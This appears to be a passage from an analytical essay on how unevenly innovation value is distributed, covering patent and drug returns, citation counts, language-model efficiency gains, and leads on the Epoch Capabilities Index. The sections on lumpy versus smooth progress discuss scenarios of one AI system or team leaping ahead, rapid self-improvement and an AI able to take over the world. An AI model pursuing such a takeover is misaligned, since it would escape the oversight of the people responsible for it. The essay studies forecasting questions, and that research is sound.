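| Companies that went public, 1983–86 | 110 | 62% | 0.82 | 13 |
| Drugs introduced in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 | 23 |
| Drugs introduced in 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 | 17 |

Every estimate is below 2, and only the two for drugs are above 1. With so few drugs in the tails, the standard errors are at least 0.25 and 0.33, so neither estimate rules out an α of 1. The drug estimates may also be too high, because they are calculated with the same profit margin for every drug, and best-selling drugs plausibly have larger margins.

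Scherer and colleagues got lower values of α, between 0.32 and 0.77, when they fitted whole samples instead of the right tails. The plots of rank against value therefore curve downwards on logarithmic axes, as they would for a lognormal, and the economists conclude that the lognormal usually fits best. With a lognormal of σ = 2.5, the top tenth would hold 89 per cent of the total value, and the Hill estimate of α from the top 81 of 772 draws would be about 0.84. The corresponding figures for the German patents were 88 per cent and 0.87.

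The curvature is not conclusive evidence against a power law, however. In one of their simulations, values drawn from an exact power law with α = 0.5 also produced a curved plot when each patent could raise or lower the value of its neighbours.

However, *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* found that a lognormal fitted the most valuable German patents of 1977 better than a power law did. Schankerman's 1998 study inferred patent values from the fees that owners paid to renew French patents. According to *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*, the study found that the lognormal fitted best in all four fields it covered.

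In *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (2004; journal version 2007), Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall but argue that their tails are heavier than a lognormal's. They applied the Hill estimator to Harvard's licence revenues, choosing the threshold from the data. They used maximum likelihood for Dutch and British patents, whose owners had reported values in bands. Their estimates of α for financial returns are around 0.7. They conclude that the variance, and possibly even the mean, may not exist.

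The lead can depend heavily on a single observation. Scherer and colleagues calculated what $1,000 set aside in 1983 for each of 110 companies that went public would have been worth at the end of 1995. The best investment was Adobe, at $77,565, and the second-best was Concord Computing, at $74,130, a relative lead of 4 per cent. They had missed Microsoft in their search, which would have reached $129,958. Including Microsoft raises the relative lead to 40 per cent.

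The tail also grew heavier over time. Among the 52 surviving companies and Microsoft, α for the top quarter was 1.25 in 1987, but it had dropped to 0.95 by 1991 and to 0.72 by 1995. Monthly percentage changes in value were mostly random. A long series of random percentage changes produces a lognormal whose σ keeps increasing, so an estimate of α partly reflects how long after the invention one measures its value.

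The risk of failure alone does not seem to explain such skewed results. Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 firms with realistic chances of technical, commercial and financial success but the same potential profit. The top tenth earned 24 per cent of the total, far less than in any of the real data.

In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) conclude that funders should judge a research programme by its few big successes, and that even a large portfolio leaves considerable risk. This advice does not depend on α being below 1. Under a lognormal with σ = 2.5, the total value of a thousand projects has a standard deviation of 72 per cent of its mean.

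### Citation counts

Citations have thinner tails than financial returns. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Papers from 14 fields, including aerospace engineering and developmental biology, then fell close to a single lognormal curve with σ² = 1.3, or σ of about 1.14. In mathematics, the most cited of 8,440 papers from 1999 had 191 citations, or 0.4 per cent of the field's total. That was 32 times the field's average, close to the 35 times that would be typical under this lognormal.

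The similarity between fields' citation distributions, which the economist Robin Hanson has used in an argument about AI progress, is only approximate. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, examined about 750,000 papers in 184 fields. If every field had the same citation distribution after scaling, about 10 per cent of each field's papers would be in the top tenth overall. The share ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in the materials science of paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 per cent in 55 fields, whereas chance would produce about 13 such fields.

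Part of the disagreement comes from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with 14 expected by chance. According to the review *Science of science* (2022), nearly all fields have very similar curves if one also adjusts an exponent for each field, which amounts to letting σ vary.

The lognormal may not describe the most cited papers. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) found a lognormal over most of the range but a power law for the largest counts, with a tail index of about 1.8, which would imply a finite mean and an infinite variance. But the Hill estimator would give a similar index, about 1.9, for the top tenth of a lognormal with σ = 1.14, so the estimate alone does not rule out a lognormal tail.

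For patents, Silverberg and Verspagen estimated an α of 3 to 5 from citations and about 0.7 from financial returns. If patents ranked in the same order on both measures, these estimates would imply that value rises as roughly the fourth to seventh power of citations. A patent with twice as many citations as another could then be worth about 16 to 128 times as much. Many patents probably also rank differently on the two measures.

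Citations may misstate the size of an advance. Radicchi and colleagues note that a citation often does not reflect a paper's merit, and that authors cite their own work and use some ideas without citing their sources. Papers with more authors also tend to receive more citations. According to *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020), a paper's later citations depend partly on its early citation history and on how well it attracted attention. Two equally useful results could therefore have very different citation counts.

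Scaling citations by field also removes information about differences between fields. After scaling, an aerospace paper with 20 citations ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100. Radicchi and colleagues stress that the aerospace paper isn't necessarily more important, since an advance in a narrow field may matter less to science or society. Scaled citations suggest how uneven papers are within a field, but they can't show whether one field's best discovery was worth a hundred times another's.

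### Efficiency gains in language models

For AI, the most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues measure a better training method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an old method uses computation C and a new one needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). They let this gain vary with C, whereas earlier work usually treated it as a single number.

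The first experiments were ablations, which replaced one component of a small model with an older or simpler version and measured how much more training the model then needed. The model was a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a suitable range. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67×, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Different schedules for the size of the optimiser's adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

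These gains did not multiply. If they had, a model with four of the changes would have been 3.55 times as efficient as one with none, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

They then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. For each architecture, they fitted a power law to the loss, a measure of the error in predicting unseen text, after subtracting a floor of 1.9 that no model can beat:

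loss − 1.9 = A·C^(−a).

The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage grows. The gain, meaning the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the early-style Transformer's at equal loss, rises as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, where C is the Transformer's computation. It therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

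Extrapolating these curves to 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a total gain of 3,360×.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Natural logarithm | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 5.9 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 1.3 | 16% |
| Other changes together | 2.6× | 1.0 | 12% |

Chinchilla rebalancing changed how developers divide computation between larger models and more training text. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most additional computation into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Among the other changes, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, gave an estimated 2× gain.

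Measured as a factor, the best gain is 95 times the second-best, a relative lead of 0.99. Measured in logarithms, it is 4.5 times the second-best, a relative lead of 0.78. Logarithms are the better measure here because the gains multiply. If we measured raw computation saved instead, each change's share would depend on the order of the changes. The Transformer would account for 99.7 per cent of the saving if it came first and 10 per cent if it came last.

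A ratio of 4.5 between logarithms is large. If the log gains of eight innovations were independent exponential draws, the best would be at least 4.5 times the second-best in only 1.5 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent under a power law with α = 1. This is some evidence for a heavy tail even in logarithms, but it comes from a single contest, and the Transformer's gain depends on the scale of the models tested. In the small models, the architecture alone gave a gain of about 6×, so its logarithm was about 2.6 times that of the mixture-of-experts gain. Eight exponential draws produce a ratio at least that large in about 10 per cent of cases.

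*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a similar range of sizes. He wrote that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. One gain of 10× equals about 13 gains of 1.2× multiplied together, so whether the rare large gains dominate depends on how many small ones there are. The passage gives no counts.

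### A large discovery that paid out gradually

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation used in training. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated the gain at about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. It rose to 352× by 2023, or about 29 per cent a year, which required larger training runs but no further change of architecture.

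The gain from Chinchilla rebalancing also grew with scale. The paper's formula gives about 1.2× at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7× at 2023 compute and about 7× at 10²³. Much of this gain may come from the Transformer. The computation used for notable models grew by about 4.1× a year, or nearly 5,000-fold in six years, which would multiply the Transformer's advantage by about 16. Starting from 77×, this gives roughly 1,200×, close to the product of 352 and 3.7. If so, rebalancing recovered an advantage that was lost under the older rule, and the two could be counted as one discovery.

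A developer with little compute would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better methods was perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ operations. They also warn that a method that becomes hundreds of times as efficient at large scale may look only modestly better in a small test, which makes such discoveries hard to recognise early.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison. Suppose developers keep training mixture-of-experts Transformers with ever more computation. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. A smooth upward trend in efficiency can therefore come from one old discovery and rising computation budgets, without a steady supply of new ideas.

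### Uncertainty in the estimate

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude in computation. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and says the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that searching more thoroughly for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

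Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total would change if the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger. With the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing together accounted for most of the gain in every case. Their earlier abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the later figure, but attributes a similar share, close to 90 per cent, to changes that depend on scale.

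The second-best gain is also uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that found much larger gains from mixture-of-experts models, 7× at 10²² operations and 20× at 10²⁰. Either would put mixture-of-experts in second place. The Transformer's log gain would then be 3 times the second-best if the mixture-of-experts gain is 7×, or twice if it is 20×.

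The decomposition covers few innovations and stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models bring a gain equivalent to about 10× more training computation, although they take more computation to run. The study also included no experiments on training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and public text collections of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data gave a 12× gain and better designs 3.7×. They measured performance on question-answering benchmarks instead of loss, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues. As a rough illustration, multiplying the 3,360× by 12 to include data would reduce the Transformer's share of the log gain from 72 to 55 per cent.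 The gain from data came from several collections with different sources and filtering methods, so it probably consists of many smaller improvements.

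## The argument from tails to lumpy or smooth AI progress

The Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the log gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for language models. If one team made the next discovery of that size and kept it secret, it might leap far ahead of every rival. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, have argued since 2008 about how likely this is. The argument for such a leap has four premises:

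1. The sizes of discoveries have a heavy tail.
2. Capability depends on a few discoveries rather than on many.
3. The team that makes a large discovery can keep it from its rivals.
4. A large discovery soon becomes a large gain in capability.

Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers. But he expects it to come from many AI systems of similar ability around the world, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a single system could overtake all the others.

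### Support and objections for the premises

The best evidence for a heavy tail is the financial returns on inventions, for which many estimates of α are below 1. At α = 0.7, the largest of many draws exceeds the sum of all the others 37 per cent of the time. But profits can exaggerate differences in quality. If most buyers choose the best product, one that is 5 per cent better than its rival may earn many times as much, so capability could have a thin tail even where profits have a heavy one.

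If intelligence were simple, capability would depend on few discoveries. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives reasons to think intelligence is simple. (AGI means AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.) One reason is that evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, and another is that the mental steps needed to play Go might be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require. AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused a sudden jump.

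Hanson objected, in a 2019 interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most of the value of tools lies in specialised ones. He thinks the same is true of what people learn at school and work, and of what gives firms and nations their advantages. If intelligence has only ten pieces, each can be large, but if it has 100,000, most must be small.

The number of missing pieces also affects how much warning there would be. Suppose a single missing discovery could come at any time, with an average wait of 20 years. It then has about a 5 per cent chance of coming within the next year. If a hundred smaller discoveries have to come one after another, each with an average wait of a fifth of a year, the total wait still averages 20 years. But its standard deviation is only two years, and success within the next year is practically impossible. Hanson made the same point with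 an average wait of two centuries.

A team could keep a discovery to itself if rivals lacked the means to use it. If a method's gains grow with computation, as the Transformer's did, a rival with little computing power might see no reason to copy it. Other leading developers adopted the Transformer after Google researchers published it, and outside researchers matched OpenAI's matrix multiplication exponent within a month, but both discoveries were public, so neither is evidence of how long a secret would last.

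The main reasons to expect a large discovery to raise capability quickly are that software is easy to copy and that AI can help improve AI. AI Impacts answers that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already runs on many machines, so copying can amplify a jump but not create one. It adds that feedback loops are common but rarely become dominant. AI Impacts wrote this before 2020, when AI systems contributed much less to AI research than they do now. Hanson expects a delay because big ideas usually need many small complementary insights before they work well.

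### Hanson's case for smooth progress

In 2018 Hanson argued that one team could leap ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, with fewer and larger advances than in other fields. He wrote that, according to research on innovation, most of the value usually comes from many small advances. In the interview with AI Impacts, he gave the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Its performance improved somewhat unevenly, but the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement.

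This is hard to reconcile with the data on patents, start-ups and drugs, where the top tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the total. However, those data leave out the many small improvements that nobody patents or sells separately. Also, the top tenth of 772 patents is 77 patents, and for one team to leap ahead, a single discovery would have to matter that much.

Hanson's other evidence was that the distribution of citations is nearly the same in every field. He proposed testing whether a few machine learning papers receive an unusually large share of the field's citations, as they should if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields. He expected that they would not. The distributions do differ between fields, but only modestly.

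He conceded that this argument could fail if the number of citations depends on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose one field has five advances of sizes 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another has five of sizes 1,000, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the best paper in any field gets 500 citations, the second-best 200, and so on, the two fields have identical citation counts, but the best advance makes up a third of the total size of advances in the first field and 99 per cent in the second.

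Hanson thought it unlikely that citations follow rank in this way, and asked for clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. But the test would be much weaker even if citations followed rank only roughly. The financial returns from patents have a far heavier tail than their citations, which suggests that citations understate large differences in value. Companies also keep some of their most valuable AI research secret, and unpublished work receives no citations.

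### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. ("Foom" is his word for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities, originally through self-improvement.) The first AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned without human games or hand-made features. It was superhuman after three days of playing against itself, and it became the strongest version so far.

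Yudkowsky thought this supported several parts of his argument. A simpler design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary, although Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to prevent sudden gains. One laboratory had pulled ahead without relying on components from many other companies. Yudkowsky suggested that it had chips others couldn't easily get, or knew better how to use published ideas, or both. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level, without any AI improving itself.

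Yudkowsky had lost money betting against progress that fast. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed game in which a program can practise against itself.

Hanson replied that computer science already had simple tools with superhuman results, such as sorting and linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and doubted that any collection of simple tools would be enough for the whole range of human work. In 2019 he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

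He also replied that one large AI advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of such advances are distributed, just as one very large earthquake should hardly change the estimate for earthquakes. He added that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

### How much one very large result should change the estimate

Whether the statistical reply is right depends on which distributions one considers possible. Suppose that every result has a size of at least 1, and take three hypotheses:

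- the size is 1 plus an exponential amount with mean 1;
- the size follows a power law with α = 2;
- the size follows a power law with α = 1.

The exponential and the power law with α = 2 both have a mean of 2. The probability that a single result exceeds 20 is about 6 in a billion under the exponential, 1 in 400 under the power law with α = 2, and 1 in 20 under the power law with α = 1.

Someone finds that the largest of 100 results exceeds 20. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. This observation has a probability of 22 per cent under α = 2 and 0.00006 per cent under the exponential, a ratio of about 400,000. Even a person who had given odds of 1,000 to 1 against the power law should now give about 400 to 1 in its favour. One very large result can therefore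 be enough to decide between a thin tail and a heavy one.

Hanson, however, described the value of tools as following a power law, which has a heavy tail. Earthquakes are a standard example of a power law. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore closer to a choice between α = 2 and α = 1 than to one between a thin tail and a heavy tail. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent probability that AI has α = 1 and a 90 per cent probability that it has α = 2.

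| Results searched | Chance that the largest exceeds 20, α = 2 | Same chance, α = 1 | Probability of α = 1 after seeing this | Probability of α = 1 if the next result also exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 40% | 64% | 97% |
| 100 | 22% | 99% | 33% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 100% | 11% | 71% |

Hanson's reply holds when there are a thousand results but fails when there are only ten. Among a thousand results, one above 20 is expected under either hypothesis, so finding it raises the probability of α = 1 only from 10 to 11 per cent. Among ten results, the same discovery raises the probability from 10 to 64 per cent.

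A second large result immediately afterwards is strong evidence in every row, because it is a single draw that nobody selected for its size. A single draw above 20 is twenty times as likely under α = 1 as under α = 2.

Data on ordinary results also make an estimate of α more stable. Suppose that 99 earlier results fit α = 2 exactly, with an average logarithm of 0.5. A new result of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, which raises the average to 0.525 and lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.9. With only nine earlier results, the estimate would fall to 1.3. But the earlier results have to come from the same distribution as the new one. If AI might differ from other technologies, the α for AI would remain uncertain even after a thousand measurements of locomotives.

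AlphaGo Zero stood out among many AI results, so the case with a thousand results seems closer to the truth than the case with ten, and Hanson was probably right that AlphaGo Zero should change the estimate only a little. It is less clear whether a second lump has followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented on a copy of Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applies to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat more specialised programs using a simple Transformer and a great deal of computation. But Kokotajlo picked them out afterwards from many AI systems, so they are weaker evidence than a large result immediately after AlphaGo Zero would have been.

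### Christiano's argument that a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that economic incentives would make progress smoother. He expects somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because the slightly worse AI would already be very valuable. If a team can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another team could probably have profited six months earlier by raising half as much for a weaker one.

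Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow take-off, although growth would still be far faster than today's.

Even with random draws from a power law with α = 2, only a quarter of new bests are more than twice as good as the previous best. The steps could be smaller still if incentives lead developers to build useful intermediate versions instead of waiting for a lucky discovery.

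The difference between humans and chimpanzees looks like a counterexample to smooth progress, because their brains are similar but humans have achieved far more. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that humans still show that a small change in design can greatly change ability.

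Yudkowsky also pointed out that a slightly worse version of a technology can have a much smaller effect. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons, the neutron count falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If each produces an average of 1.001, the count rises by about the same factor.

Christiano's argument therefore requires the weaker version to be useful and to come early enough for rivals to learn from it. A weaker AI that appeared one week before the powerful one would do little to prevent a leap.

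### AI Impacts and the base rate of discontinuities

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, or jumps, in the progress of past technologies. It measured each one by the number of years by which progress came ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been improving by 2 points a year. If a new invention scores 800, the gain of 200 points equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

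AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Twelve had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and equaled 100 years or more of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a new superconductor. Neither of the two AI trends, for chess programs and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

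AI Impacts had argued earlier, after verifying about five cases, that the base rate of large discontinuities was extremely low and that it had seen no convincing reason to expect a higher rate for AGI. After the larger survey, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The large, clear ones occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, but accounted for 14 per cent of total progress on average.

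The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead used 50 technologies that its author considered roughly random. Between 8 and 24 per cent of them had a big discontinuity, and technologies that ever had one had about a 1 per cent chance of one each year. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of 0.08 to 0.24 per cent a year for any given technology, similar to AI Impacts' 0.1 per cent, although the definitions differ. A comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* also uses a sample of 50 technologies and argues that the 5 per cent base rate assumed in that discussion is much too low.

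At 0.1 per cent a year, any one measure of AI progress would have about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in ten years. Someone who followed a hundred such measures for ten years should expect to see about one large jump.

Measuring discontinuities in years of progress makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models implies that training efficiency grew 2.83-fold a year. At that rate, a sudden tenfold gain would be a discontinuity of about two years, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of about 33,000×. The Transformer's 352× gain would count as less than six years even if it had come all at once. The lack of ten-year discontinuities in AI is therefore weak evidence against large sudden gains.

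The result also depends on which trend is used. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, everything except the Transformer multiplied efficiency by only about 1.23 a year. Against that trend, a sudden gain of 352× would be a discontinuity of about 29 years. AI Impacts found a similar problem with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one.

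### Smooth progress from heavy tails and jumps from thin ones

Heavy-tailed discoveries can produce smooth progress if their gains arrive gradually, as the Transformer's did while computing budgets grew. If a discovery multiplies efficiency by 100 at a constant growth rate over ten years, efficiency grows by 58 per cent a year. Progress can also be smooth because gains average out, as they do across products in Kortum's model. If an index gives equal weight to 50 skills with the same score, a discovery that doubles one of the scores raises the index by only 2 per cent.

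Conversely, small improvements can produce a jump when together they cross a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane in 1903 was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained speed and range in many small steps. These steps did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across it, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

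The first intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A jump was unavoidable because a ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it reaches about 7,000 knots early in its flight. The jump did not depend on an unusually large discovery, and Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

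AI could have similar thresholds. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task in 0.003 per cent of attempts. Its success rate rises to 37 per cent if its accuracy per step is 99 per cent, and to 90 per cent if its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. A steady fall in the error rate can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

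A jump in the record need not give one team a long lead, because rivals that share most of the small improvements are likely to approach a threshold at about the same time. In 1919, for example, several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic after a newspaper had offered a large prize.

### Opposite conclusions from one study

Gundlach and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that progress comes in bursts, with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement. They also conclude that limits on computing power could slow the improvement of algorithms, since the largest gains depended on increases in computing power.

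In an online discussion of the study, one reader took it as evidence against a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software without additional hardware. The reader reasoned that the improvements had been small, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, whose value grew with computing budgets. Another reader disagreed, arguing that if two changes produced about 90 per cent of the progress, nobody could know what a third would do.

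Two changes are a very small sample. If such changes come at random and at a constant average rate, two in 11 years give a 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate of one every 45 years to one every 18 months.

The readers also had different situations in mind. If computing budgets stop growing, the advantage of an existing method such as the Transformer stops growing too, which supports the first reader. But the Transformer's gains came gradually partly because researchers discovered it when training runs were much smaller. A developer who first switched from the LSTM at 2023 budgets would have gained the estimated 352× at once. A comparable discovery made when budgets are already large could bring a large gain immediately, even without more hardware, if developers recognised its value and could make it work at that scale.

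## The leads AI developers have held since 2023

Rankings of AI models directly, if imperfectly, measure how far the best developer is ahead of the second-best. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, and goes back far enough to include GPT-4's release in March 2023.

### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, and each model a capability C, which is its ECI score. The model's expected result on the benchmark is

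1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The formula uses C and D only through their difference, C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. The test results therefore don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Epoch AI sets both by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150.

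Ratios of ECI scores are not meaningful because they depend on the values assigned to the two reference models. If one model scores 174 and another 169, the first is 3 per cent higher. If the reference models were set at 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 74 and 69, and the first would be 7 per cent higher. The ECI therefore cannot be used to measure the relative lead, which stays constant under a power law and falls under a lognormal.

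The difference is 5 points in both versions, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon when the index was launched. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete about half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The ECI therefore behaves somewhat like a logarithm of the time horizon.

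The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even differences between scores depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Time at the top avoids this objection because it depends only on which model ranks first and when.

### Time at the top

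GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

GPT-4's year at the top looks like an outlier. If stays at the top were exponentially distributed with a median of seven weeks, their mean would be about ten weeks, and so would the expected gap between the longest and second-longest. The actual gap is about 38 weeks, and one that large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that competition was equally strong throughout. GPT-4 had few serious rivals in 2023, so its long stay could be due as much to their slowness as to the size of its lead.

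The 17 changes of leader are also far too many for independent draws from one fixed distribution. With such draws, the number of models would have to grow about 24-million-fold to produce 17 new bests on average. New bests kept coming because later models were built with more computing power and more accumulated research, so they were in effect drawn from a better distribution.

### Leads in points

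Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as new results come in, so a comparison is reliable only if both scores were estimated on the same date. The table uses Epoch AI's data from August 2026. It lists models that took first place between August 2025 and April 2026, each with the best model that another developer had released by then. Error ranges are in brackets.

| Date | New leader | ECI | Best rival | ECI | Lead |
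|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) | 2.9 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.5 (147.4–157.3) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) | 3.4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 (150.9–160.4) | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.5 (147.4–157.3) | 3.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7 (152.2–161.4) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 (150.9–160.4) | 1.3 |
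| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 (153.8–164.1) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 0.3 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9 (155.4–165.5) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 2.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) | 5.0 |

The seven leads average 2.6 points, and none is far larger than the others. The largest, GPT-5.5 Pro's, makes up 27 per cent of their sum. If the leads were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would make up 37 per cent on average. Under a power law with α = 0.5, it would usually make up more than half. The leads therefore look much more like ordinary variation around a constant average than like small leads with an occasional enormous one.

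That result depends on the unit. If the leads are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2.6 points, and 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the ratio of the best model's time horizon to the second-best's would follow a power law with α of about 2.8.

The error ranges are 9 to 12 points wide, and every leader's range overlaps its rival's. But neighbouring models probably share much of this error, because a wrong estimate of a benchmark's slope would move their scores in the same direction. The order of two models can therefore be fairly certain even when their individual scores are uncertain.

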